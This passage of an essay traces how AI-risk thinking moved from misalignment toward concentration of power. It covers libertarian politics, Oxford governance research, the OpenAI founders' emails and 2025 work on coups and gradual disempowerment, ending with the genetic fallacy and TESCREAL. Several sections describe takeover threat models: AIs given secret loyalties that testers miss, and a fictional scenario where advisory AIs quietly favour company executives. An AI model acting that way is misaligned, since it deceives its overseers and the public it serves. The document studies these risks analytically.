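Yudkowsky and Soares show that people with libertarian views can come to demand a state ban, and Dai shows that a former cypherpunk can worry about power that nobody seized. Four cases are enough to refute a claim that such things never happen, but they can't show how often they happen, because these people are known partly for how far their views changed or for refusing to change them. Many members of the old mailing lists changed their views gradually and left no record of it. Hal Finney died in 2014, before most of this argument began.

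Comparing a person's earlier and later views holds their background constant, but everything else can change. Between 2000 and 2026, AI grew from a mailing-list topic into an enormous industry, Thiel became one of its most powerful investors, and the institute he had funded lost faith in its own research. Any of these changes might explain why a person changed position, but they are hard to separate because they happened over the same period. The people involved have explained their reasons, but they wrote most of these explanations afterwards, and Thiel's recollection of 2003 shows how far memory can differ from the documents.

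The example of Yudkowsky and Soares could mislead because libertarians need a stronger reason than other people before they will call for regulation. Suppose a social democrat supports a treaty at a 5% risk of extinction and a libertarian only at 50%. The treaty's libertarian supporters will then be more pessimistic on average than its other supporters, even if libertarians in general are no more pessimistic than anyone else. Because the less worried libertarians don't join the campaign, an observer who looked only at campaigners could wrongly conclude that libertarian politics makes people fear AI.

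## The growth of AI governance research after 2016 as a test

Yudkowsky, Thiel and Dai changed their views individually, but between 2016 and 2018 much of the field took up AI governance, the study of how institutions, laws and politics shape the way people build and use AI. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where Bostrom had written *Superintelligence*, took on researchers who studied governments, companies and wars.

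The growth of AI governance research after 2016 is close to a natural experiment, an unplanned event that changes one thing and leaves the rest alone. The institute kept its director and many of its readers while its topics changed. If libertarian politics had kept power off the agenda, those politics should have weakened shortly before 2016. If technical beliefs were the reason, the change should have followed news about AI. But several things changed within about two years, so the test depends heavily on the order in which they happened.

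### What the Oxford researchers wrote

The work began in 2016 with *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence*, by Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn. The paper addresses states, AI firms, investors and campaigning organizations, and sets out what public policy should look like if superintelligence were on its way. Dafoe is a political scientist who had studied the causes of war, and Flynn worked with him at Oxford.

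Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in a revised version of *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, used a method meant to keep their own politics out of the analysis. For example, they asked how much more or less people should care about equality, whatever their starting views, once machines could do nearly all work. They gave the example of a guaranteed income of $40,000 a year for everyone alive. In 2017 this would have cost about $300 trillion, nearly four times what the world produced. If the world economy were 75 times larger, it would cost 5% of output. Someone who opposes a basic income today because of its cost would have much less reason to oppose it then.

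They listed several ways in which AI could concentrate wealth and power:

- Machines that replace workers shift income from wages to capital, which fewer people own.
- Whoever builds the first superintelligence may gain a lead that nobody can close.
- Automated police and surveillance could keep a regime in power without the support of the public or even of other powerful people.

The shift from wages to capital is a form of structural power. In the extreme case, one country, organization or person would own everything. Bostrom and colleagues said such extremes were more likely with superintelligence than without it, though they didn't say they were likely.

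But they also saw concentration of power as a possible remedy. They wrote that if some invention made it easy to destroy the world, it might be better for one actor to have a decisive lead and use it to stop everyone else. This was Bostrom's idea of a singleton again, so the first governance paper from Oxford treated a single dominant power as both a danger and a precaution.

Dafoe became director of the Governance of AI Program at the institute. By January 2018 he was warning of extreme inequality, a world market controlled by a few firms, and stronger authoritarian governments, according to CISAC's *Governing the AI Revolution* (2018), the notice of a talk at Stanford. In May, Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, reported his view that such risks could arise even if AI stopped improving and people only added more data, sensors and computing power.

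That August he published a research agenda for the new field. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, named four sources of catastrophe:

1. *Robust totalitarianism.* Lie detection, surveillance, persuasion and autonomous weapons move power from the public to leaders.
2. *War between great powers.* AI makes a first strike more tempting, or speeds up a crisis until people can't manage it.
3. *Misalignment.* Racing makes it more likely, because safety takes time and money.
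4. *Value erosion.* Competitors repeatedly give up what they care about in order to keep up with each other.

Dafoe said he wasn't advising readers on what to work on first, so the order isn't a ranking, but misalignment had become one danger among four. He noted that a dictator with autonomous weapons would not need the consent of officers and soldiers. He also wrote that the right institutions were probably close to necessary and sufficient for dealing with these risks, and that without such institutions, dealing with them might take a technical miracle. In 2004 Yudkowsky had thought that a designer's good intentions would achieve nothing without a technical solution.

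The agenda covers structural power at some length. Dafoe observed that the world had, in effect, one search engine, one social network and one online marketplace, and expected AI to produce more such firms. He also expected wages to shrink as a share of income. Suppose the richest tenth of a country receive 30% of all wages and 80% of all income from capital. If wages are 60% of national income, the richest tenth get half of the total. If AI cuts wages to 20% of national income, they get 70%, though nobody has cheated or threatened anyone. (The figures are invented.)

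Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and colleagues wrote about more deliberate harms in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published in February 2018. They sorted threats into digital, physical and political security. Oxford later used the same headings in a case study for the REF, Britain's national assessment of university research. Under political security, they worried most about authoritarian states, which could use AI to work out what their citizens feel and believe. They chose to leave out mass unemployment and unintended harms, so their report did not cover most of structural power.

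A year later, in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), Dafoe and Remco Zwetsloot, a doctoral student in political science, complained that analysts divided the risks of AI into accidents and misuse and missed everything else. They compared this to asking what set off an avalanche but not how the slope became so steep. Their main example is a self-driving Uber car that killed someone in early 2018. The car detected the victim in time to stop, but engineers had switched off its emergency brake. They feared that sudden braking would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive, which a better vision system wouldn't have changed.

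Zwetsloot and Dafoe called such dangers structural risks. The term covers markets that AI shifts in favor of big companies, but it is broader than structural power because it also includes nuclear crises that nobody wants. Jess Whittlestone and a co-author later tried to explain the idea more clearly in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*.

| Work | Government as a danger | Company as a danger | Harm that nobody intends |
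|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom and colleagues, 2016–2018 | Yes, a regime that needs no supporters | As a possible owner of everything | Yes, as income moves to capital |
| Brundage and colleagues, 2018 | Yes, above all authoritarian states | Seldom | Left out on purpose |
| Dafoe, 2018 | Yes | Yes, as monopolies | Yes |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019 | As rivals who may stumble into war | As monopolies and as careless competitors | Yes, the main subject |

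### The founders of OpenAI and the fear of a dictator

Meanwhile some entrepreneurs were having a similar argument in private. It became public through a lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI, which he had founded in 2015 with Sam Altman, the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, the engineer Greg Brockman and others. OpenAI (2024) published a selection of the founders' emails to support its side, so the selection can't be neutral. But they wrote the emails to each other at the time, which makes them better evidence than most recollections.

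*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* begins in May 2015 with Altman telling Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't stop itself from developing AI. If so, he thought, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Altman concluded that the wrong company mustn't own AI. Yudkowsky, who in 2001 also believed that nobody could prevent AI for long, had concluded that somebody must find the right goals for it.

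Musk felt the same about DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014. According to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, he wrote in 2016 that DeepMind was causing him extreme mental stress and accused it of a "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

By the summer of 2017 the founders also had the practical problem of getting enough computers to stay competitive. Sutskever explained in June that universities had been able to compete with Google because a large cluster let a laboratory run many experiments but couldn't speed up a single big one. Large clusters could now speed up a single experiment, and the smallest cluster a team needed to compete had grown ten to a hundred times larger. In July he guessed that AGI might take up to $10 billion of hardware. Hibbard had told Yudkowsky in 2003 that power would follow the largest computers, and Sutskever had now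 reached the same view from his own experiments.

The founders agreed that they needed a for-profit company to raise the money, but fell out over who would run it. OpenAI reports that Musk wanted majority ownership, full control and the post of chief executive. On 20 September, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman that OpenAI existed "to avoid an AGI dictatorship" and that the proposed structure could leave Musk with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", according to Futurism. They reminded him that he feared a dictatorship under DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, and said that they feared it too. In his reply that afternoon, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, Musk called the letter the final straw. He left the board in February 2018.

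In its April 2018 Charter, OpenAI committed to avoid uses of AI that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". It also promised to stop competing with a careful project with good values, and to help it instead, if that project gets close to AGI first. This second commitment makes sense for someone who fears a reckless race, but it would leave the world with fewer independent projects.

The letters are a problem for the neglect reading. Critics often describe Musk and Altman as libertarians, yet the two feared Google from the beginning, partly out of self-interest because it was their strongest competitor, and their colleagues soon feared Musk. These fears were also narrow. They were about one person or firm ending up in command, a danger that a libertarian can easily recognize, and the remedy was to arrange the ownership of a private company more carefully. The letters don't mention Dafoe's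 worry about a country where wages no longer matter.

### What had changed by then

Of the possible explanations for the growth of AI governance research after 2016, a change in the field's politics fits the timing worst. The libertarian share of LessWrong had already fallen to a quarter by 2014, and no survey shows a sharp change around 2016. If a decline in libertarians had been enough to start research on power, that research should have begun earlier.

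Politics outside the field changed suddenly in 2016, when British voters chose to leave the European Union and Americans elected Donald Trump. People who had taken stable democracies for granted began to worry about them. Dafoe's agenda cites research that found more support for Trump in districts more exposed to automation. These political changes may have made inequality and authoritarian government seem more urgent to researchers of any party. But the concerns in the 2016 paper follow closely enough from Bostrom's earlier work that the votes aren't needed to explain them.

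Rivalry between the United States and China came too late to have started the research. The Chinese government announced its plan to lead the world in AI in July 2017. Dafoe's first draft dates from the same month, and the Oxford paper was already a year old. Earlier that year, Dafoe had been asking effective altruists to study what he called AI grand strategy. The plan did affect the people at OpenAI. Musk sent Brockman an article about it and suggested it might be another reason to change course. Brockman replied with a path from non-profit to for-profit and then, at an unspecified date, to a government project.

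The role of funding is harder to determine. Bostrom and colleagues thank the European Research Council and the Future of Life Institute, which had received $10 million from Musk in 2015 for AI safety research. Dafoe credits the wording of his four risks to Daniel Dewey, who worked on AI grants at Open Philanthropy. So at least some of the people who funded work on misalignment had no objection to work on power, and one helped define it. But funders had become more interested in AI for the same reasons as everyone else, and their money may have supported the change without causing it.

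The researchers' training explains more than their politics does. Philosophers and programmers founded the field, and unsurprisingly they saw AI risk as a problem in the philosophy and engineering of minds. Dafoe and Zwetsloot saw arms races, monopolies and weak institutions, which political scientists study. They wrote in 2019 that social scientists, apart from some economists, had been slow to pay attention to AI. If so, the field lacked political scientists partly because few were interested. A critic could reply that an organization offering a theory of superintelligent minds was unlikely to interest them.

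Progress in AI is the explanation that best fits the timing of this growth. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in March 2016. Deep learning, which trains large networks of artificial neurons on data, had suddenly begun to solve problems that had resisted decades of effort, and it improved with more computing power. People could now see which companies were likely to own advanced AI, which nobody on the Extropians list could have known in 2000.

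### Which predictions held

MIRI is a rough control group. Its researchers saw the same news as the Oxford institute and shared some of its donors, but they didn't bring in political scientists, and they kept working on misalignment. Advances in AI alone therefore didn't lead everyone to study power, which suggests that personnel mattered. But MIRI's researchers also believed more firmly than Dafoe that nobody would be able to control a superintelligence, so their technical beliefs might also explain the difference.

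If the neglect reading is right, corporate and structural power should have entered the field as topics with newcomers from outside its old circles, and in large part they did. The old members should also have shown some reluctance, but there's little sign of that. Bostrom co-wrote the first paper and had written about the "owners" of a superintelligence in 2002. Dafoe thanks Yudkowsky and Soares for comments, conversations or related work, which doesn't look like resistance, though it isn't an endorsement.

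If the wariness reading is right, libertarians should have led the way once usable AI came into view. Several did speak up around then. Thiel remarked in January 2018 that AI is communist, and the OpenAI letters date from 2015 to 2017. But the research came from political scientists and from Bostrom, who was not a libertarian.

The technical reading does best on timing. On that reading, news about AI should change people's threat models, and the news of 2016 came just before the new work. But researchers added power to their list of threats without giving up misalignment, so the news seems to have widened their concerns more than it corrected an old mistake. The technical reading also implies that the important news should have been that AIs obey their makers, and in 2018 nobody had much evidence of that. People had learned instead that AI was coming sooner than expected and needed a lot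 of hardware.

Dafoe wrote in his agenda that questions about domestic politics, including inequality and surveillance, matter less if AGI arrives within ten years. If it arrives slowly, AI will change elections, wages and policing long before it changes anything else. So the more gradually someone expected AI to develop, the more reason they had to study power, much as in Hibbard's disagreement with Yudkowsky.

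### Coups and gradual disempowerment

Work on structural risks grew slowly for some years after 2019. GovAI, the successor to Dafoe's program, listed in its report for 2020 a paper on how AI that could learn from less data would affect market concentration, among other things. Dafoe (2022) again put inequality, turbulence and authoritarianism first among his extreme risks. *What we're missing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, still argued that structural risks were neglected while misalignment and misuse got attention.

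Two works of 2025 brought power much closer to the center. In January, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues published *Gradual Disempowerment*, which describes how people might lose control without a coup or a rebellion by machines:

1. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. This dependence is a large part of why institutions treat ordinary people tolerably well.
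2. AI becomes cheaper and better than people at one job after another, and each organization replaces its staff for sensible reasons.
3. Governments then live mostly on taxes from AI firms and need their citizens less.
4. Money from the automated economy shapes laws and culture, which makes the change harder to reverse.

Nobody in the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe breaks a contract or uses force, so it is the kind of harm that critics say libertarians can't see. Dafoe's value erosion and Bostrom's 2002 scenario about hobbyists are similar, but Kulveit and colleagues made this kind of harm the main threat.

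In April, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group in Oxford, published *AI-Enabled Coups*. They gave three reasons why AI could let a few people seize a country. Leaders could staff the army and the government with AIs loyal to them alone. The people who train AIs could give them secret loyalties that testers fail to notice. And a handful of people could have sole access to the AIs that are best at tasks such as hacking or military planning. They worried about company executives as much as heads of state.

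Davidson has pointed out that this threat model is almost the same as the usual one. In both, somebody builds a superhuman AI that takes over, either for itself because it is misaligned or for the small group that controls it. Yudkowsky's example of an imaginary Dennis who thinks he should own the world suggests that a writer who could describe one case in detail in 2004 had most of what was needed to describe the other.

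80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* combines both kinds of danger in a fictional scenario. A company called Apex AI automates its own research in 2029. The US government, afraid of China, puts all AI development under a council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and builds the council's computer systems. By 2032, AI companies pay most federal taxes. When the president proposes to block a merger that would give one company 60% of the country's AI computing power, the council's AIs forecast economic collapse and the proposal fails. By 2035, the executives could seize power openly, but they don't need to, because the AIs that advise everybody quietly favor them.

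A libertarian could recognize much of this story, since the company wins through government favors and deception. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar described a plainer version in which elections continue, nobody has a job, and voters choose whoever offers the best handouts while a few rich people decide everything else. She thinks coups, wealth and the public's declining understanding of events are most dangerous in combination.

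Hadshar's reasons are largely technical. She said that if AI stayed at its current level forever, she would expect only moderate concentration of power, of a kind seen before in history. She fears AI that can do nearly all human work, because a rich person could then turn money into labor almost at once, without recruiting, persuading or managing anyone. Dafoe thought in 2018 that even the AI of that time could cause extreme harm, so he and Hadshar agree about the danger but disagree about how capable AI must be to cause it.

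They also differ on speed. Dafoe thought domestic power mattered more if AI developed slowly, while the researchers of 2025 worry partly because it could develop quickly. If AI begins to improve itself, the leading company may pull so far ahead that nobody can check it. Both assume that the AIs will mostly do what somebody wants. A LessWrong member who called for more work on power in 2026 openly assumed that researchers had more or less solved this part of alignment, while admitting that this was a lot to ask. These threat models therefore depend more on whether people can control AI than on how fast it develops, as in Yudkowsky's exchange with Hibbard.

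### Why so late?

The LessWrong member guessed that perhaps a dozen people worked full-time on extreme power concentration. 80,000 Hours puts the number at a few dozen, not all of them full-time, and ranks the problem among the most pressing in the world. Libertarians had long been a minority in the field, so it seems odd that so few people had taken up the problem.

Researchers gave misaligned superintelligence much more attention than coups, and beliefs about control explain this better than the distance of the danger does. Distance can't explain the difference, because nobody could have used the AI of 2018 for a coup, but nobody could have built a misaligned superintelligence in 2001 either, and MIRI's researchers had worked on that for more than twenty years. For most of that time, many researchers thought that an AI capable of conquering a country would escape its owners. From about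 2022, millions of people used chatbots that mostly did what they were asked, and it became easier to imagine an owner who kept control. This change fits the technical reading well, and fits the dates better than the news of 2016 does.

The remedies that governance researchers favored may also have kept them from treating concentrated power as a threat. In July 2023 a large group of them published *Frontier AI Regulation*, which discussed licenses for the developers of the most capable models. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, replied that such rules would hand control of AI to a few companies and officials. One of the paper's lead authors later said that it had acknowledged all of Howard's main points on one page. That is true, but concentration appeared there as a drawback of regulation and not as a threat in itself. People who want a strong regulator have a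 reason not to dwell on the dangers it might pose, which is a form of solution aversion.

Richard Ngo has taken this idea furthest. He worked on OpenAI's governance team before he resigned, according to the podcast Manifold. Ngo (2025), in *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking*, divides the history of AI safety and effective altruism into three waves:

- From 2005 to 2013 a few people in Oxford and on blogs worked out the basic ideas.
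- Then came mobilization, with *Superintelligence*, Open Philanthropy, OpenAI and DeepMind's safety team.
- The third wave began when the field started to affect national politics, around the time of ChatGPT and the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of effective altruism's biggest donors.

He thinks the first two waves rewarded original ideas and a few big successes, while the third needs people who understand politics and history, of whom the field has too few. On this account, the field turned to questions of power late because it had been too small for its politics to matter much.

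Ngo also sees two camps. One fears anarchy, such as a terrorist making a bioweapon with an AI's help, and wants central control. He associates this camp with Democrats and the East Coast. The other fears that a few people will control AI, wants AI spread widely, and is closer to Republicans and to Musk. He thinks most people in AI safety lean toward the first camp, and he leans toward the second.

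If Ngo is right, the neglect reading gets the effect of libertarianism backwards, and power concentration got little attention because the field had moved away from libertarianism and the people who remained trusted experts and regulators. The survey trends fit this explanation about as well as they fit any other. But his evidence is mostly his impressions of people he knows, and he told his audience to discount his claims. Musk, his example of a man worried about concentration, is also an awkward choice, since Sutskever's letter to Musk accused him of wanting absolute control for himself.

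Readers of Ngo's talk raised a better objection, that the American left worries a great deal about the power of technology companies and had been campaigning to break them up. One reader added that most of these people don't believe in catastrophic risk from AI, and so aren't in the field. The field therefore had few members of either group most likely to warn about concentrated power, since libertarians had become a minority and opponents of monopoly had mostly never joined. This plausibly explains the delay, and it depends much more on the politics of the field's majority than on the politics of its founders.

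Employment may also have mattered. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thank OpenAI for institutional support, and many safety researchers now work for the companies whose executives would be the suspects in a coup. These companies might not mind research on coups, and OpenAI seems to have wanted it once, judging by its Charter. Still, employees must find it easier to study how an AI could betray their company than how its chief executive could betray the public.

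### Other things that changed

If the new interest dates to 2025, events in Washington may have contributed to it. Trump returned to office that January, and Musk, who owned an AI company, briefly had a large role in cutting the federal workforce. Some on the left saw this as an attempt to take over the bureaucracy. *AI-Enabled Coups* appeared three months later, and readers may have taken it more seriously because of this. But work on it had probably begun before the inauguration, and *Gradual Disempowerment* came out within days of Trump taking office, so these events can explain the papers' audience better than their ideas.

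AI agents also improved quickly in 2024 and 2025, and the field grew. A bigger field can work on problems that a small one has to leave alone. If 5% of researchers work on power, that is one person in a field of 20 and 50 people in a field of 1,000, although the field's priorities are the same. The number of people working on power is therefore a poor measure of whether anyone changed their mind. The share would be more useful, and someone could work it out by sorting public grant records by threat and year.

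Even the share would need careful interpretation, because 80,000 Hours has contributed to the shortage it describes. It tells most readers to keep power concentration in mind but not to work on it directly, since the subject is young and clumsy efforts could make matters worse.

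## Whether a belief's political origin counts against it

Even if the neglect reading is entirely right, and libertarian politics is why the early AI risk thinkers feared the machine and overlooked the company that owned it, a superintelligence with the wrong goals could still kill everyone. Research into the Extropians list can't settle whether it would, because that depends on how such machines behave.

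### Causes and reasons

Logic textbooks warn against the genetic fallacy, which means judging a belief by its origin. The philosopher of science Maarten Boudry gives an example in *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021). Nazi Germany was the first country to ban smoking in public, and its scientists were among the first to show that smoking causes cancer. When other countries considered bans decades later, tobacco companies brought up the Nazis, though this had no bearing on whether smoking causes cancer.

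The genetic fallacy can also involve treating a belief's origin as a reason to accept it. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, imagines a politician who supports gun control only because a study predicts she will lose her seat otherwise. Her motive doesn't make the policy wrong, nor would her courage make it right if she supported it despite losing donations.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave the standard account of why origins don't matter. In *Experience and Prediction* (1938) he separated the context of discovery, or how a thinker arrives at an idea, from the context of justification, or how the thinker defends it in public. A mathematician may find a theorem by luck or in a dream, but has to publish a proof. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, philosophers who adopted the distinction studied only justification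 and left discovery to psychologists and sociologists. On their view, the politics of the Extropians list belongs to discovery, and Yudkowsky's argument that intelligence doesn't bring kindness with it needs a defense of its own.

Reichenbach's distinction has a political history too. Richardson argues in *Freedom in a Scientific Society* that Reichenbach wanted people to be free to adopt beliefs but obliged to submit them to checks that anyone could carry out. This resembles the problem of tolerance in a liberal democracy, and Reichenbach's circle thought a rational, socialist, democratic society was the only real alternative to fascism. Anyone who rejected the distinction because of these politics would be judging it by its origin, which is the mistake it guards against.

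C. S. Lewis, the British novelist and Christian essayist, coined the word "Bulverism" for assuming that your opponents are wrong and explaining how they became so silly, instead of refuting them. In a 1941 essay, which Futility Closet (2023) excerpts, he invented Ezekiel Bulver, who at the age of five heard his father prove something about triangles and his mother answer, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Bulver concluded that he never needed to refute anyone. Lewis thought you should first show that someone is wrong, and only then, if you like, look for the cause of the mistake. If a man believes he has a large balance at the bank, someone has to check his arithmetic to find out whether this is wishful thinking, because studying his character can't settle it.

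### When an origin is evidence

Lewis's advice suits bank accounts because anyone with the statements can do the sum. In 2001 nobody could check claims about superintelligence this way, because there was no such machine to examine. People relied on analogies and their own judgment, and a person's background can distort that judgment.

Boudry therefore thinks that a belief's origins are irrelevant only when the independent evidence is very strong. Otherwise a debunking argument can work by showing that people would hold the belief whether or not it was true, because the process that produced it doesn't respond to the truth. The philosopher Guy Kahane calls this an "off-track process". In a Ouija séance, for instance, the players rest their fingers on a cup that spells out messages. They push it without noticing, through tiny muscle movements. The cup would move in the same way if there were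 no ghosts, so the messages are no evidence of ghosts.

A successful debunking removes support for a belief but isn't evidence against it. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance that misalignment is a serious danger, then learns that most members of a clever, well-read group believe it is. If 60% of such people would believe this if it were true and 20% if it were false, the group's opinion should raise the 10% to 25%. If the group's politics would have led 60% of its members to believe it either way, their opinion is no evidence and the figure should stay at 10%. Someone who has studied the arguments directly loses very little support for their view.

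Klement makes the same point with a magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random. Learning that a friend got a belief from the toy doesn't show that the belief is false, since the toy is right half the time. (This assumes evenly balanced questions. A long, detailed prediction from a random source is nearly always wrong, because most such predictions are.) To show from its origin alone that a belief is probably false, a critic must show that the source is wrong more often than chance, and Klement thinks such sources are rare. Nobody has shown that libertarians are wrong about AI more often than chance.

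He also identifies a case in which pointing to a belief's origin is a good reply. Some arguments infer that a claim is probably true from the fact that people believe it. "So many brilliant people worry about superintelligence that there must be something in it" is an argument of this kind, and a fair reply is that those people learned the worry from each other on a mailing list. The same reply doesn't work against Yudkowsky's objection to Hibbard that a machine rewarded for smiles would prefer mannequins, because that objection doesn't depend on who believes it.

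In *The Genetic Fallacy*, Yudkowsky (2008) gave the example of the chemist August Kekulé, who first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream. Experiments have since confirmed the ring, so the dream no longer matters. Yudkowsky advised readers not to expect to learn much about a technical question by psychoanalyzing the people who argue about it. But he also told them to be extremely suspicious if they still believed ideas that came from a source they had later rejected. Hal Finney, an old acquaintance of his from the Extropians list, suggested calling the legitimate use of a belief's origin in judging it "the genetic heuristic".

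Yudkowsky's rule applies well to his own views. In 2000 he traced his opposition to bans to his libertarian background, and he has since given up that opposition. By his own advice, he should then have re-examined any other beliefs that came from that background. One that may have come from it is his view that it hardly matters who owns the first superintelligence. The title of his 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that he still holds this view. He may have re-examined it and found that the technical reasons were enough.

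The sociologist David Bloor went further than Boudry, arguing in *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976) that sociologists should explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of cause. Historians had tended to say that people made mistakes because of religion or class and got things right because of the evidence. Bloor's readers often cite the historian Paul Forman's claim that German physicists began to give up strict causality after the First World War because the public mood had turned against mechanical science. If Forman is right, which other historians dispute, a cultural fashion prepared physicists to accept quantum mechanics, one of the best-confirmed theories there is.

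Bloor's rule is a useful check on both sides of this dispute. A critic breaks it by attributing Yudkowsky's fear of AI to his politics but their own fear of Google to the facts. An AI safety researcher does so by attributing Dale Carrico's scepticism to his left-wing politics but their own alarm to logic. A reader's comment under A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017) points out that Lewis had noticed the same trick in the Bulverist, who claims to have reasons and says that everyone else has only causes. Philosophers have objected to Bloor that good evidence is sometimes the whole explanation of why people believe something. Applied to the early AI risk thinkers, that objection is the technical reading.

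### Seven ideologies and one family tree

The best-known argument from origins about AI appears in a 2024 *First Monday* paper by Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist. (Longtermists think the effects of our actions on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.) The paper's acronym, TESCREAL, stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism, the least familiar of these, is the hope that people will merge with technology and spread through space.

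Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarizes the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. In outline, its argument goes like this:

1. The seven ideologies share many members and "have a common genealogy going back to first-wave eugenics", the movement that tried to improve the human stock by controlling who had children.
2. They drive the race to build AGI, and billionaires who sympathize with them pay for much of it.
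3. The old discriminatory attitudes therefore survive in the race, and its products harm marginalized groups.
4. Nobody can design proper safety tests for a system that is supposed to do everything.
5. Talk of extinction lets companies call themselves safety organizations while they release unsafe products, centralize power and escape accountability.

Transhumanism's lineage includes Julian Huxley. Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, an article by Torres, notes that he was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Torres also cites an email in which Bostrom told the Extropians list that Black people were less intelligent than white people. Bostrom later apologized for using a racial slur in the email but, Torres says, did not withdraw the claim.

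The fourth step would be just as strong whoever had come up with the idea of AGI. The fifth is about what companies do, which anyone can check by looking at them. Only the third depends on the idea's origins, and it is the weakest. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, claims that racism and sexism remain widespread in the movement to build AGI because the goal has its roots in eugenics. But showing that people in the movement are racist now requires evidence about people alive today, such as Bostrom's email. The goal's history adds little to such evidence and proves nothing about them on its own.

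An old idea also has many sources, so a critic can choose which ones to emphasize. Bell and Taillandier's history of transhumanism begins with Haldane and Bernal, who both wanted to abolish capitalism. By emphasizing those two, a critic could argue that Silicon Valley is carrying out a socialist plan.

Gebru and Torres acknowledge that not everyone who works on AGI holds these views. Globaia, in the notes to a simplified version of their paper, adds that many such people don't know how close they are to these views. That is probably true, but it raises the same problem as Golumbia's account of cyberlibertarians, who could also hold a view without knowing it.

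None of the five steps shows that misalignment isn't dangerous. Torres explains why people fear it, and names longtermism as a major reason, since longtermists think the worst part of extinction is the loss of trillions of people who would otherwise have lived. This explanation fits the dates poorly, because Torres places the start of longtermism in the early 2010s and Yudkowsky was warning about extinction in 2000. Bostrom's 2003 calculation of lost future lives is an early version of the idea, but it came after Yudkowsky's warning. People can also object to the death of eight billion living people without counting future lives.

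Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay in *Asterisk* magazine, says the real disagreement is about facts. People who think AI might wipe us out within thirty years worry about AI, and people who don't think so worry more about climate change. Brennan grants that the acronym is useful to outsiders, who may not notice how much the two sides in Silicon Valley take for granted. In Brennan's comparison, a medieval peasant listening to Republicans and Democrats would notice mainly that both believe in elections. But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who accepts one of the seven ideas as accepting them all.

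Brennan's example is more damaging than that complaint. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research, and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delaying it will cause deaths, yet Gebru and Torres count both as TESCREALists. If the same bundle of beliefs leads one man to expect doom and the other abundance, it can't be what made Yudkowsky choose his threat model. Torres replies in effect that utopia and apocalypse are two versions of one faith. That may explain why both men think AI matters so much, but not why only one of them fears it.

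James Hughes, who spent years attacking libertarian transhumanists, and Eli Sennesh, a postdoctoral researcher at Vanderbilt University, also reject the argument. In "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL", they object that Gebru and Torres write as if a hidden network connected these ideas to racism and the far right, and ignore each philosophy's progressive wing. Hughes has an interest in saying so, because he led one of those wings, but his surveys from 2003 and 2005 support him. They found that people on the left outnumbered libertarians in the World Transhumanist Association. Calling the argument a conspiracy theory goes too far, though, because the overlap between the groups is public and large, and most of the seven labels fit Bostrom.

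People were still using the argument in 2026. In May, the personal blog Third Bit (2026) argued that if trillions of future people are at stake, any policy that helps bring them into existence seems justified, whatever harm it does now. Democratic institutions then look like "a liability", because they are slow and answer to people who don't share that vision. The post's main example is Peter Thiel and his 2009 essay against democracy.

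Thiel is a poor example for this purpose. His essay was about libertarians losing elections, not about trillions of future people, and he has since turned against Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Those two want treaties and stronger government, so the doctrine has led its best-known believers to quite different politics. Yudkowsky's 2003 remarks to Hibbard about Congress would have been a better example. The post also mentions that Thiel, one of the Singularity Institute's largest donors, advised founders in his book *Zero to One* to aim for a monopoly. This bears on the neglect reading because he recommended corporate dominance rather than merely overlooking it.

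### Where nobody looks

A belief's origin is much better evidence about how a group divided its attention than about whether the belief is true. The validity of a proof doesn't depend on who wrote it, but nobody proves that a question is worth asking. Reichenbach thought that some choices scientists make, including the choice of what science is for, are neither true nor false, and that some of these choices make bodies of knowledge diverge permanently. The nineteenth-century philosopher William Whewell made a related point about discovery. He thought that only a prepared mind notices the important fact, and compared the fact to a spark that fires a gun "already loaded and pointed".

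A reader's comment under Yudkowsky's essay on the genetic fallacy describes how honest people can go wrong this way. A drug company expects that side effect X could sink its new drug. Its scientists test carefully for X and prove that the drug doesn't cause it, but they spend nearly all their time on X and so never think of side effect Y. The drug may still be dangerous even though every result they published is true.

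The same thing can happen to a field that studies catastrophes. Suppose there are ten serious ways misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe, and ten serious ways a company that owns AI could cause one. A researcher who spends a year on either danger has a 10% chance of finding any particular one of the ten ways. Suppose also that 18 of the field's 20 researchers work on misalignment and two work on companies.

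After a year the field can expect to have found 8.5 of the ten routes through misalignment, because the chance that all 18 people miss a given route is 0.9^18, or 15%. It can expect to have found 1.9 of the ten through companies. A newcomer who reads all the papers will conclude that misalignment is more than four times as dangerous, although the example assumes the two are equally dangerous. No reviewer can find the error, because none of the papers contains a false statement.

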